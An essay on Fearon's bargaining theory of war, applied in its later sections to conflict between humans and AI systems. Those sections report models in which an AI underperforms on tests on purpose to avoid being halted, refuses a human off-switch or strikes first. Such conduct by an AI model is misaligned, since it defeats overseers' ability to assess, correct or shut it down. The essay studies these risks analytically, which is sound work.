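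Fearon makes a similar objection to Waltz's claim that wars occur because nothing prevents them. The absence of a world government explains why two states can fight, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would waste something they could have shared.

The model assumes that the states can divide whatever they are fighting over, and that neither seeks risk. A leader who preferred an even chance of everything or nothing to half for certain might choose war even when offered a fair settlement. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, though he mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

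### Private information and bluffing

States can fail to reach a settlement if they disagree about their chances of winning a war. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. If war costs each side 0.1, A demands at least 0.7 and B offers at most 0.6, so no settlement satisfies both. In general, the bargaining range disappears when A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the combined costs of war. Here the difference is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2.

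The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin with a disagreement of this kind. But Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational actors with the same information would reach the same estimate. Rational states can disagree only because of private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. If so, A and B could share what they know, agree on an estimate and avoid the war.

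But each side also wants a good deal. If A persuades B that A's chance of winning really is 0.8, the most that B will offer rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If B persuades A that the chance is only 0.5, A's minimum demand falls from 0.7 to 0.4. Each would therefore claim to be strong whether or not it was, and since both know this, neither has much reason to believe the other.

War can happen even if both sides agree about their strength. Suppose they agree that p is 0.6 and A's cost is 0.1, but A doesn't know whether B's cost is 0.1 or 0.35, and considers the two equally likely. B will concede up to 0.7 if its cost is low and up to 0.95 if its cost is high. If A demands 0.7, it is sure to get it. If A demands 0.95, it has an even chance of getting 0.95 or a war worth 0.5, for an average of 0.725. A therefore does better by making the larger demand and risking war.

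B could announce that its cost is low. But it would want A to believe this whether or not it was true, because A would then demand only 0.7. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and demands 0.95 anyway. Fearon proves more generally that if announcements cost nothing and A doesn't choose its demands at random, talking changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

To be believed, B has to do something that it would not do if it expected heavy losses from war. It might mobilise its army, station troops abroad or make a public threat that would damage its leaders' standing at home if they backed down. Such signals can work, but they often do so by making war more likely, because a bluffing state could also mobilise if doing so carried no risk.

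States sometimes also hide their strength. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. Fearon points out that the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and that Japan would have endangered its plan by explaining it. Russia refused to make real concessions and lost the war that followed.

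### Promises that a stronger state would break

Even two states with no secrets from each other may fight because of a commitment problem, in which both prefer a deal to war but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it. The clearest example is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks now so that it won't have to bargain from weakness later.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is available in each of two periods, and a war would leave each side 0.2 worse off, whoever wins. The declining side would win a war now with probability 0.9, but its chance of winning will fall to 0.2 in the second period. A war now settles who gets the prize in both periods, so it is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 to the declining side.

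To keep the peace, the rising side can give up the whole prize in the first period. In the second period, however, it could fight and win with probability 0.8, which would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It won't settle for less than 0.6, so the declining side can expect at most 0.4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to the declining side, which does better by attacking now.

Both sides could do better than an immediate war, which is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 0 to the rising side. If the rising side could bind itself to take only 0.3 in the second period, it would get 0.3 and the declining side would get 1.7 instead of 1.6. But when the second period came, the rising side would have no reason to accept 0.3 when it could get 0.6 by fighting. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* notes that both states know in advance that such a guarantee would be worthless.

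In this example, neither side is mistaken or changes its aims. The declining side attacks to avoid the bad peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear a future attack. Fearon explains the American-led war over Kuwait in 1991 partly in this way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but it could have driven a harder bargain if it had controlled much more of the world's oil.

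The shift in power must be large for this to happen. If the declining side's chance fell only to 0.6, the rising side could get just 0.2 by fighting later, so it could credibly leave the other side 0.8. Peace would then be worth up to 1.8 to the declining side. The rising side can also give away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon suggests this helps explain why European powers that gained territory were traditionally expected to let their rivals gain some too.

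### Powell's general condition

Fearon described two other commitment problems. One arises when striking first gives a large advantage. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks and 0.45 when B attacks, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A needs a share of at least 0.65 to refrain from attacking, while B will refrain only if A gets at most 0.55, so no division satisfies both. The other arises when the disputed territory is itself a source of military power. Stalin seems to have wanted some small Finnish islands for the defence of Leningrad. In 1939 Finland refused to cede them, partly because the Finns thought he would use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

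Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that these cases have the same structure as preventive war, because in each one a peaceful choice now shifts power to the other side. A state that keeps negotiating when it could strike first gives its rival the chance to strike first, and a state that hands over a mountain pass makes its rival stronger in the next negotiation.

Let T be everything that the two sides have to divide, now and later. Let D be what the declining side can expect by fighting now, and let R₀ and R₁ be what the rising side can expect by fighting now and later. The most that the rising side can credibly leave the declining side is T − R₁, so war follows if D is greater than this. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, we can rearrange this as

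$$R_1 - R_0 > T - (D + R_0)$$

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting now. In the two-period case, the shift is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, and the saving is 2 − (1.6 + 0) = 0.4. The shift is larger, so the declining state attacks.

The condition explains why some concessions are more dangerous than others. Powell discusses Fearon's later finding that a state can give up territory little by little without war if each concession changes the military balance only slightly. A concession can lead to war when even a small piece of land would sharply raise the other side's chances of winning.

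Powell also identifies a commitment problem that requires no shift in power. If two states must stay heavily armed forever to deter each other, one may prefer a single war that could end the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

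Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that no existing version of the commitment problem meets Blainey's requirement that a theory of why wars start should also explain why they end. In the two-period case, war solves the problem because the winner takes everything permanently, but most wars leave both states in existence and still unable to make binding promises.

### Indivisible goods

Fearon's third possible cause of war is that the states can't divide what they want. Only one prince can be king of Spain, and a dispute over the choice set off the Franco-Prussian War in 1870. If neither possible outcome lies in the bargaining range, two rational states might fight.

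Fearon found indivisible stakes a less convincing cause of war than his other two. Most disputes involve several issues, so the side that gives way on one can gain on another or take money. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, likewise notes that side payments often make up for indivisible stakes. Rivals for a throne could even take turns ruling, though Fearon admits that this would have broken too many conventions to work in Spain.

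Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility isn't a separate cause. Suppose A and B want a holy site that they can't share, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and war would do each of them 0.1 in damage. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Drawing lots, with a 0.6 chance for A, would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both should prefer it. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing, and could still get 0.3 on average by going to war. The draw fails because the loser won't accept the result, which is a commitment problem.

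### July 1914

After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in June 1914, Germany secretly supported Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Fearon finds both of his main causes of war in the weeks that followed.

On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but Germany's leaders gave it little weight. Three days earlier Germany's foreign secretary had told its ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A bluffing Russian government would have said the same thing as one ready to fight.

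The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had his own reasons to conceal the truth. If Germany looked like the aggressor, he could lose the support of the Social Democrats and turn British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. Britain's foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then it was harder for anyone to back down.

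German leaders also feared that Russia's army would keep growing. A stronger Russia could pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which might destabilise Austria-Hungary, and it could not credibly promise to hold back. But Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria have its way. The fear probably made them more willing to risk war.

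The documents are good evidence that officials discounted warnings and hid their intentions, but they can't show whether Germany would have restrained Austria if it had been certain that Britain would fight. They also don't contain the quantities the model uses, so we can't check whether the expected shift in power was larger than the losses that peace was expected to avoid. Bethmann's concern about the Social Democrats also fits poorly with a model in which Germany is one actor.

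Fearon himself raises a problem for the idea that rational states go to war over private information about their strength. If state B refuses to back down, a rational state A should suspect that B is stronger than A had thought and lower its estimate of its own chances of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis, though they often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He concludes that limits on people's ability to reason about complicated wars may matter more than military secrets.

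Private information and commitment problems also don't easily explain why war came in 1914 and not in an earlier Balkan crisis, since governments always have secrets and can never make fully binding promises. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example where A demands 0.95, a historian who knew everything A knew still couldn't predict whether B would fight.

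Powell thinks the Second World War fits the informational explanation less well. In the standard model, a state that knows exactly what its opponent will accept always prefers to offer that much and avoid war. But as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in 1939, it became less willing to satisfy him. Powell grants that the documents do not settle whether Hitler would have invaded Poland that September if he had been sure Britain would fight. But by the summer of 1940, Hitler was attacking Britain because it had refused to give way.

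### One estimate, one cost and one utility

Fearon admits that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject. In his model, each state must have one estimate of its chances of winning, one cost of war and one utility for each settlement, but it doesn't have to be a real person.

Officials often disagree about the odds. Fearon notes that estimates varied within the Japanese leadership in 1904. If A's generals put its chance of winning at 0.8 and its diplomats put it at 0.5, its minimum demand is 0.7 or 0.4, depending on whose estimate counts. As with Kennedy's advisers, giving each official a fixed amount of influence doesn't solve this. To say that a state has private information is also to assume that the state knows whatever its officials know, but an admiral may hide his fleet's weaknesses from his own government as well as from the enemy.

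A state's single cost of war has to combine deaths, taxes and lost trade, which fall on different people. Its utility function also has to rank settlements that different groups want for different reasons. If one settlement gives state A a port and another gives it farmland, the navy and the farmers may disagree about which is better, and voting may not settle it.

The model also keeps each state's aims fixed, but a real government has to worry that its rival's next government will want different things. In this respect, treating states as lasting persons makes the commitment problem look easier to solve than it is.

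### Leaders who gain from wars that others pay for

If a leader bears none of the costs of a war, there may still be a peaceful deal. In the original case, p is 0.6 and each side's costs are 0.1. If A's ruler ignores A's costs but values territory as the country does, he demands 0.6 instead of 0.5, and B will still concede up to 0.7. The range is half as wide, so a bluff or a shift in power could more easily close it, but it disappears only if the leader also gets something from war that he can't get from an equally good settlement.

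Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, define political bias as the difference between the decision-maker's ratio of risks to rewards in a war and the ratio for the whole country. Without this bias, one country can always pay the other enough to avoid war, as long as they can enforce the agreement. If the bias on either side is strong enough, in some cases no payment can prevent war.

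War might improve a leader's chance of staying in office. In one of Powell's models, two factions compete to govern state A, and victory in war helps whichever faction is in power. Suppose A would beat state B with probability 0.6, and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B, so both states would prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68.

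Now suppose that whichever faction governs A takes 80% of what A has, and the other takes 20%. The current governing faction has a 50% chance of keeping power after a settlement, but a 90% chance after a victory. It can expect half of what A gets in a settlement, but 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of what A gets from a victory. War is worth 0.74 × 0.48, or about 0.355, to this faction. The best settlement B would offer is worth only 0.34 to it, so it chooses war.

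As Powell points out, the states in this model would not go to war if they were unitary actors. Both of A's factions could still gain from peace if the opposition promised the governing faction a large enough share after taking power. But once in office, the opposition would have no reason to keep its promise.

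## The bargaining model applied to AI systems

Fearon's model applies to any two parties, states or not, that want the same resources, can hurt each other and would both lose something by fighting. Goldstein uses it to ask whether AI systems and humanity would go to war, and concludes there is a significant chance they would. Goldstein's paper appeared online in July 2025 and in print in *AI & Society* in January 2026.

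Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can anticipate what others will do and plan around it, and have roughly human-level power. Such systems could carry out serious cyber, drone or biological attacks, but humans could still resist them. He assumes that both sides mostly act rationally and leaves open whether the AI side is one system or many.

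He gives two reasons to expect AI systems' goals to conflict with humans' goals. Developers train AI systems with rewards that only approximate what the developers want, so a system may learn a different goal. Because of instrumental convergence, it would also tend to seek resources and autonomy at humans' expense.

Goldstein measures the cost of war by the share d of the disputed resources that fighting would destroy. The winner takes the rest. With p again as A's chance of winning, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, and the bargaining range for A's share x is

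$$p(1-d) < x < 1-(1-p)(1-d)$$

In his example, p is 0.5 and war destroys a fifth of the resources, so war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. A will accept any share above 0.4, and B will concede up to 0.6, which leaves B with 0.4. (The preprint's text mistakenly gives B's war payoff as the upper limit, which would shrink the range to a single point.) The range is again as wide as the total cost of war, which is now d.

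### Disagreement about who would win

States that go to war have often fought each other before, with familiar weapons, but nobody has fought a war against AI systems, and much of the fighting might be over information or control of computer networks. Developers measure AI capabilities largely with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and there is no obvious way to estimate the chance of winning a war from a score on a multiple-choice test. Biological weapons that could devastate humans might do nothing to AI systems. Goldstein adds that AI systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, and that nobody understands very well how they reach their decisions.

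This makes the outcome hard to predict, but the two sides could still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems may analyse evidence differently from humans. Each side will have the usual incentive to bluff, and bluffs may work better when nobody has a good estimate to compare them with. People may also be overconfident.

Someone who assumes that AI systems will always be docile tools in effect puts humanity's chance of winning a war against them at 1. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, that person would demand at least 0.8 of the total for humanity and offer the AI side at most 0.2. An AI system would then prefer war if it put its own chance of winning above 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

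This example fits badly with the assumption that both sides are rational. Goldstein wants to show that war could break out even if each side plays its best strategy, but people who refuse to consider the evidence are not playing theirs. On Fearon's account, a strictly rationalist version of the argument has to rely on private information. There could be plenty of it, held mostly by the AI system, which may have read a great deal about human armies while humans know much less about what it can do.

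To reduce disagreement, Goldstein recommends better tests of militarily relevant abilities, war games and more research into how AI systems work internally. He also wants developers to build systems that analyse evidence much as humans do.

Better tests help only if the system tries to do well on them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models a case in which humans would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable. Let V be what continuing is worth to a highly capable system, and η the chance that testers notice it underperforming on purpose. If highly capable systems are not too common, each hides its ability whenever the loss from hiding is less than (1 − η)V. For example, if continuing is worth 10 and testers catch half of all attempts, a system would accept a loss of up to 5 to look weak.

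In this model, even a system that shares human goals has a reason to hide its ability if it values continuing to run. A system that scores poorly on a test may therefore be hiding its ability, and doing so would not prove that it is hostile. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt a system on its capability alone.

### Power shifts, self-improvement and off-switches

Goldstein thinks the balance of power would keep moving towards AI systems. Language models have improved fairly regularly as developers have used more data and computing power, and developers have a financial reason to keep adding both. AI systems may also help to improve AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. Humanity would then be the declining side in a preventive war. An AI system that expected humanity to attack before the system grew stronger might strike first.

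Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as AI models grew. This worries Goldstein because sudden shifts in power are harder to settle by bargaining than gradual ones. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from obtaining a weapon that would have changed the balance of power at once.

Test scores can jump suddenly even when a system's underlying ability improves smoothly. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed and a system gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. This is only limited reassurance, because an attack on a power grid may also have ten steps that must all succeed, so the ability to carry one out could jump in the same way.

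Some deals would shift power, as ceding the Finnish islands that Stalin wanted in 1939 might have done. Goldstein's examples are a right for AI systems to improve themselves and an off-switch controlled by humans. Suppose that each side now has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.4 to each. With an off-switch, humanity's chance would rise to 0.9, and it could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a later war. It could not then credibly promise to leave the AI side more than 0.28. Because this is less than the 0.4 the AI side could expect from war now, it would rather fight than accept the switch, whatever humans offered in return.

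A right to self-improvement creates the same problem in reverse. If it would raise the AI side's chance of winning to 0.9, humanity could expect at most 0.28 afterwards and would do better to fight now.

Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift power somewhat, but one is possible with these numbers. If the AI side's chance of winning rose only to 0.75, it could expect 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 from a later war and could credibly leave humanity 0.4, which is as much as humanity can get by fighting now. The difficulty is stopping the improvement there. If humanity expected it to continue until the AI side was certain to win, humanity could count on only 0.2 and would have reason to fight at once.

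Goldstein therefore proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. A cap would have to bind the competing companies and states that build AI systems.

### Focal points for limiting a war

Once a war has started, both sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein models this choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If a side believes the other will hold back with probability q, it expects 0.4q from holding back and 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) from fighting a total war, so it does better by holding back if q is above one half.

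The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can form such expectations without a treaty by relying on focal points, which are solutions that stand out to everyone. For example, if several people can win a prize only by all choosing the same positive number without communicating, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline can be a focal point because the enemy can recognise it as a stopping place, unlike an arbitrary point on a plain. Using nuclear weapons or poison gas crosses an equally clear line.

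Schelling added that a limit works better if both sides can cross it. A state has more reason to spare enemy civilians if its own civilians are exposed to retaliation. Goldstein argues that AI systems may have no cities or territory, and no civilians, since any of them might be able to fight. Their data centres may stand inside human cities, so humans might not be able to attack them without killing many people. Distance usually weakens an attacking army, but it may have much less effect on software.

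This argument is more about how bad a war would be than whether one would start. It may also understate what the two sides would have in common. A language model learns from human writing, including much about the Geneva Conventions and the taboo on nuclear weapons, so it may recognise the same limits humans do. Recognising a limit doesn't give a system a reason to respect it, but an AI system that depends on human-built power stations would have a reason to spare them, and so would humans.

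Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetries. One option is to give AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could at least be about its borders. Another comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that enemies publish price lists for their attacks. Each human city might then correspond to a particular computing cluster. But this might work badly if the AI side has backup copies elsewhere, because losing a cluster would then harm it far less than losing a city would harm humans.

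Two of Goldstein's remedies conflict. He wants AI systems to resemble humans so that the two sides can understand each other, but he also suggests designing the systems to be very different from one another so that they find it hard to unite. Systems that can't unite may also struggle to keep a truce.

### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein excludes AI systems that are dramatically stronger than humans, because they would lose almost nothing in a war. He compares this case to people stepping on anthills. One critic of his argument says that an AI catastrophe should be imagined this way, as closer to a hurricane or an asteroid than to a war. People could not negotiate in such a catastrophe, and studying how they might bargain would do little to help them.

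Comparing an AI system to a hurricane is misleading in one respect, because a system that plans ahead could respond to threats or offers. But humans would need something to threaten it with or offer it, and even then they might gain little under the bargaining model. If the AI side had a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1% of the resources, some peaceful settlements would still be better for both sides than war, but they would leave humanity with only about 1% to 2% of the resources.

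Mohseni therefore compares a peaceful bargain with the world before AI, not with war. He argues against the hope that humans and AI systems will go on benefiting from each other because each needs the other, a relationship biologists call mutualism. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans this may be less than they had before AI existed.

In his model, humans and a single AI side divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and x_h is the share they need to be as well off as before AI. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, x_h is a quarter. Let θ be the AI side's independence, meaning the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If it cooperates with humans, it keeps 1 − x of the resources and uses them at full productivity. If it takes everything,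 its output is only θ of the maximum. An AI side that cares nothing for humans therefore accepts a deal only if 1 − x > θ, so trade can leave humans better off than before AI only if

$$x_h < 1-\theta$$

If x_h is a quarter, this condition holds until AI systems can produce three-quarters of their full output alone. The AI side's overall capability cancels out of the condition because it multiplies both what the AI side gets from cooperation and what it could get alone. Humans may also need some minimum share to keep working, and that share must satisfy the same condition. Even when the condition holds, a very strong bargainer may give humans only enough to keep them working, which could be less than they had before.

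Humans can also gain leverage by threatening to do damage. If the AI side would lose a fraction γ of its maximum output when bargaining failed, the condition becomes roughly x_h < 1 − θ + γ. Mohseni assumes that γ shrinks as AI systems become more capable, because the same damage is a smaller share of what they can produce. But γ may not always shrink. Small nuclear powers can deter much stronger states partly because a richer enemy has more cities and industry to lose. An AI system that still relied on a few large data centres might be similarly vulnerable.

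Once AI systems are fully independent and humans can no longer impose serious costs on them, humans can stay as well off as before only if the systems care about them. Mohseni measures this care by α, the weight that the AI side gives to human welfare, with 1 − α left for its own goal. Let κ be the value of one unit of resources to that goal, and b_H be human welfare before AI. To accept leaving humans the share x_h, the AI side must value their welfare at least as much as the output it gives up, so

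$$\alpha b_H \geq (1-\alpha)\,\kappa x_h$$

He sets b_H at about 0.63. If x_h is a quarter, the required α is at least 0.28 when κ is 1, 0.80 when it is 10 and 0.98 when it is 100. The exact figures depend on the units, but α has to approach 1 if κ keeps growing while human needs stay the same. If AI also makes resources more productive for humans at the same rate, x_h shrinks as κ grows, and the required α doesn't rise. Near-perfect care is therefore required only if the AI side's use for extra resources grows faster than human needs shrink.

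Mohseni explicitly assumes several other trends, including that AI systems become more independent as they become more capable. Much of his conclusion follows from that assumption. Trade can't protect humans if they contribute nothing and the AI side gains from every resource it takes. But the model shows that humans should watch how much AI systems still need from them, as well as how capable the systems are. It also allows for a better outcome, in which an independent AI side wants nothing that humans have and leaves them alone.

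Care may also be hard to preserve when there are many AI systems. If systems that keep more resources spread faster, a variant that leaves humans nothing has an advantage over one that leaves them a quarter. In Mohseni's model, the selfish variant spreads unless the expected penalty is at least a quarter of its resources. If a variant loses half its resources when caught, monitors must catch at least half of the selfish variants.

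Divisions among humans also weaken their bargaining position. If AI systems can buy what they need from any of several identical groups of humans, the groups undercut each other until each gets only what it would have without a deal. The groups would have to act together to keep their leverage, as they do in the model that treats humanity as a single player.

### Programs that can read each other

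AI systems might be better than states at solving commitment problems. A government can't show a rival how it will decide next year, but one computer program can in principle read another. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player chooses a program that reads the other's before acting.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how this helps. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet only once both defect and get 1 each.

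Now suppose that each player submits a program with the instruction "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submitted a different program, the other player's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players will never meet again and have no reputation to protect.

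This requires that each side know which program the other will run, and that neither side can replace its program afterwards. Identical copies of an AI system could meet the first condition fairly easily by comparing their weights. Two different systems would find it harder, because each could read the other's billions of weights without knowing what the other will do. A bargain with humanity is harder still, because an AI system can't inspect human institutions such as parliaments in this way.

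*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) drops several of this approach's usual assumptions. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, can make commitments at different times, in several steps, and before either knows what the other has done. Each agent's commitments can depend on the other's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in. Otherwise, it might accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

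The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information in Fearon's sense. Fearon's two main causes of war are therefore absent, but the agents can still end up in conflict. If Alice commits to taking at least 50% and Bob to taking at least 70%, their demands total more than 100%, and neither can back down. Each may have hurried to commit first in the hope that the other would adjust. An agent might even refuse to learn about the other's commitments, to show that those commitments can't influence it.

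States face this danger too, since a leader who has publicly promised never to give up a province has less room to compromise. AI systems that could bind themselves more tightly might avoid wars that states fight because they can't trust each other. But they might also fight wars that states avoid by breaking foolish promises. Hammond and colleagues list threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks in this area, and suggest limiting some agents' power to commit themselves.

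They also count private information among the causes of conflict between advanced AI agents. More capable agents would still have reason to hide it. Even an agent that could perfectly prove how much a war would damage it would prefer to keep quiet if the truth would encourage the other side to demand more. If strong agents could easily prove their strength, others would suspect that a silent agent was weak, but proving strength might require an agent to reveal how its weapons work.

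### States that compete for advanced AI

Human-run states may fight over AI long before any AI system is a party to the conflict. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who make this argument usually assume the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. But if other governments believe this too, they have reason to attack the US project's data centres before it is finished, perhaps by cyber or conventional means.

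Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is therefore a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does too. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same, which makes cooperation look easy.

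The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning. It is so low because Katzke and Futerman think that even the winner would risk going to war, losing control of its AI system and losing its democracy. A government that valued winning at 9 would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it valued winning at more than 10, it would race whatever its rival did, and if both governments did so, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

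In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten the rival's survival. They model this as a game in which state A may be restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. State B sees a signal from A and decides whether to launch a preventive war. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

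Suppose that war would leave each side 20 worse off, and that exploiting the advantage would be worth 50 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. A might try to reassure B by giving up something valuable at the start. A restrained A would give up as much as 20 to avoid war. But an aggressive A would give up as much as 70, because it would avoid the war and later gain 50. An aggressive A would therefore make any concession that a restrained A would make, so B learns nothing from the concession. Costly signals work better as threats, because a state that doesn't want to fight has less reason to send them.

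A penalty that A incurs only if it exploits its advantage can work, because it changes what A will want to do later. In this example, the penalty must be at least 50. Ordinary damage to a state's reputation may be far too small, especially if the state would no longer need anyone's goodwill. Patell and Guest therefore consider placing valuable assets in escrow, which the United States would lose if it broke its word.

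Governments also change. Suppose that B would lose 20 by going to war and 100 if A exploited its advantage. Even if A is sincere today, B should attack if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that A will turn aggressive, because B's expected loss from not attacking would then be more than 20. In most signalling models, a state's character stays fixed, which is doubtful for a country that holds elections.

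Patell and Guest are more hopeful when B is unsure what will happen. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that A would then get it, and a 50% chance that A would then exploit it, the overall risk is 12.5%, and B does better to wait. A modest reassurance may be enough to keep the risk below 20%.

AI might also help a state make its promise credible. The United States could train its systems to refuse to help violate other countries' sovereignty. If this worked and rivals could check it, a later president would find the promise harder to break. But users often find ways around such refusals, and anyone with access to a model's weights may be able to remove them with little retraining. Rivals would also need to know that there were no secret systems without the restriction. Even if the restriction held, the systems might help invent weapons that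 could be used without them.

### Property and contract rights for AI systems

Goldstein also proposes trade, which would give both sides more to lose from a war, and democratic institutions for AI systems. He and Peter Salib developed the argument for trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, where the basic game ends with humanity and an AI system attacking each other. To avoid this outcome, Salib and Goldstein propose that the law give AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that both sides can gain more from continued trade than from an attack.

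An AI system has little reason to work for a reward that humans could take back. If it could own its earnings and sue a customer who didn't pay, human promises to it would become more credible. Suppose trade with humans is worth 3 a year to an AI system, and each year there is a 90% chance that it will continue for another. The expected value of trading is then 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. If a successful surprise attack would be worth 20, the system does better to keep trading.

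This is a promising answer to the basic game, and it doesn't require settling whether AI systems are conscious. Companies already own property and sign contracts without having feelings. But an AI system would have to want something it could buy, such as computing time. A system that cared only about a task it was already doing might have no use for an income.

The proposal becomes weaker as AI systems need humans less. If machines could do nine-tenths of what humans now supply, trade might be worth only 0.3 a year, or 3 in total, and the attack, worth 20, would look better than trade. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems for this reason. Mohseni quotes their remark that such systems "may simply not need anything from humans". He adds that if laws still restrained such systems, someone would have to enforce those laws. If the enforcer were another AI system, humans would depend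 on that system's goals instead.

Rights would also have to survive changes in human politics. A legislature that grants AI systems property can confiscate it after the next election, and a system that expected this would have less reason to forgo an early attack. Constitutional protection might help, but it would make it harder to withdraw rights that proved too generous. An AI system with secure property could save and invest, and might eventually own enough computing power to shift the balance in its favour. The legislature could limit how much an AI system may own, but it would then have to persuade the system that it wouldn't gradually lower the limit to nothing.

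## Domestic audiences and what an AI-run state might lack

A legislature that can take back an AI system's property can also reject a treaty its own government has signed. The bargaining model leaves this out because it treats each side as a single actor that either accepts a deal or fights. People who negotiate for a state usually also have to satisfy someone at home, which affects the deals they can make and the threats others will believe.

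### Putnam's two-level game

In July 1978 the leaders of seven rich countries met in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States committed to lifting price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980. A newspaper might have written that Germany gave in to its allies.

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, found that some officials sometimes welcomed foreign pressure for policies they already wanted. Officials in the West German chancellor's office and economics ministry wanted a stimulus but had little hope of overcoming the finance ministry and the central bank. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to be reluctant and "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder to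 cut its oil imports.

Putnam therefore thinks that if "the state" means its central decision-makers, we should treat it as a plural noun. He describes a negotiator as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and the other with parties, ministries and interest groups at home. The win-set is all the international agreements that would be accepted at home. Acceptance may require a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the US Senate. But any group whose cooperation the deal needs can have an informal veto. If a debtor government promises austerity to the International Monetary Fund and the unions refuse to go along, ratification has in effect failed. Autocrats can face vetoes too, for instance from their generals.

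Suppose states A and B are dividing a territory worth 1, and B will concede a share of up to 0.7. A's negotiator wants any deal that A's legislature will approve, and the two sides settle halfway between the legislature's minimum and B's maximum. If the legislature insists on at least 0.4, any share from 0.4 to 0.7 is possible, and A gets 0.55. If it insists on 0.6, the range narrows to between 0.6 and 0.7, but A gets 0.65. If it insists on 0.75, there is no deal, because B will not concede that much.

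A demanding legislature can help its negotiator. Putnam credits this point to Thomas Schelling, who observed that a negotiator's power often comes from being visibly unable to make concessions. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators.

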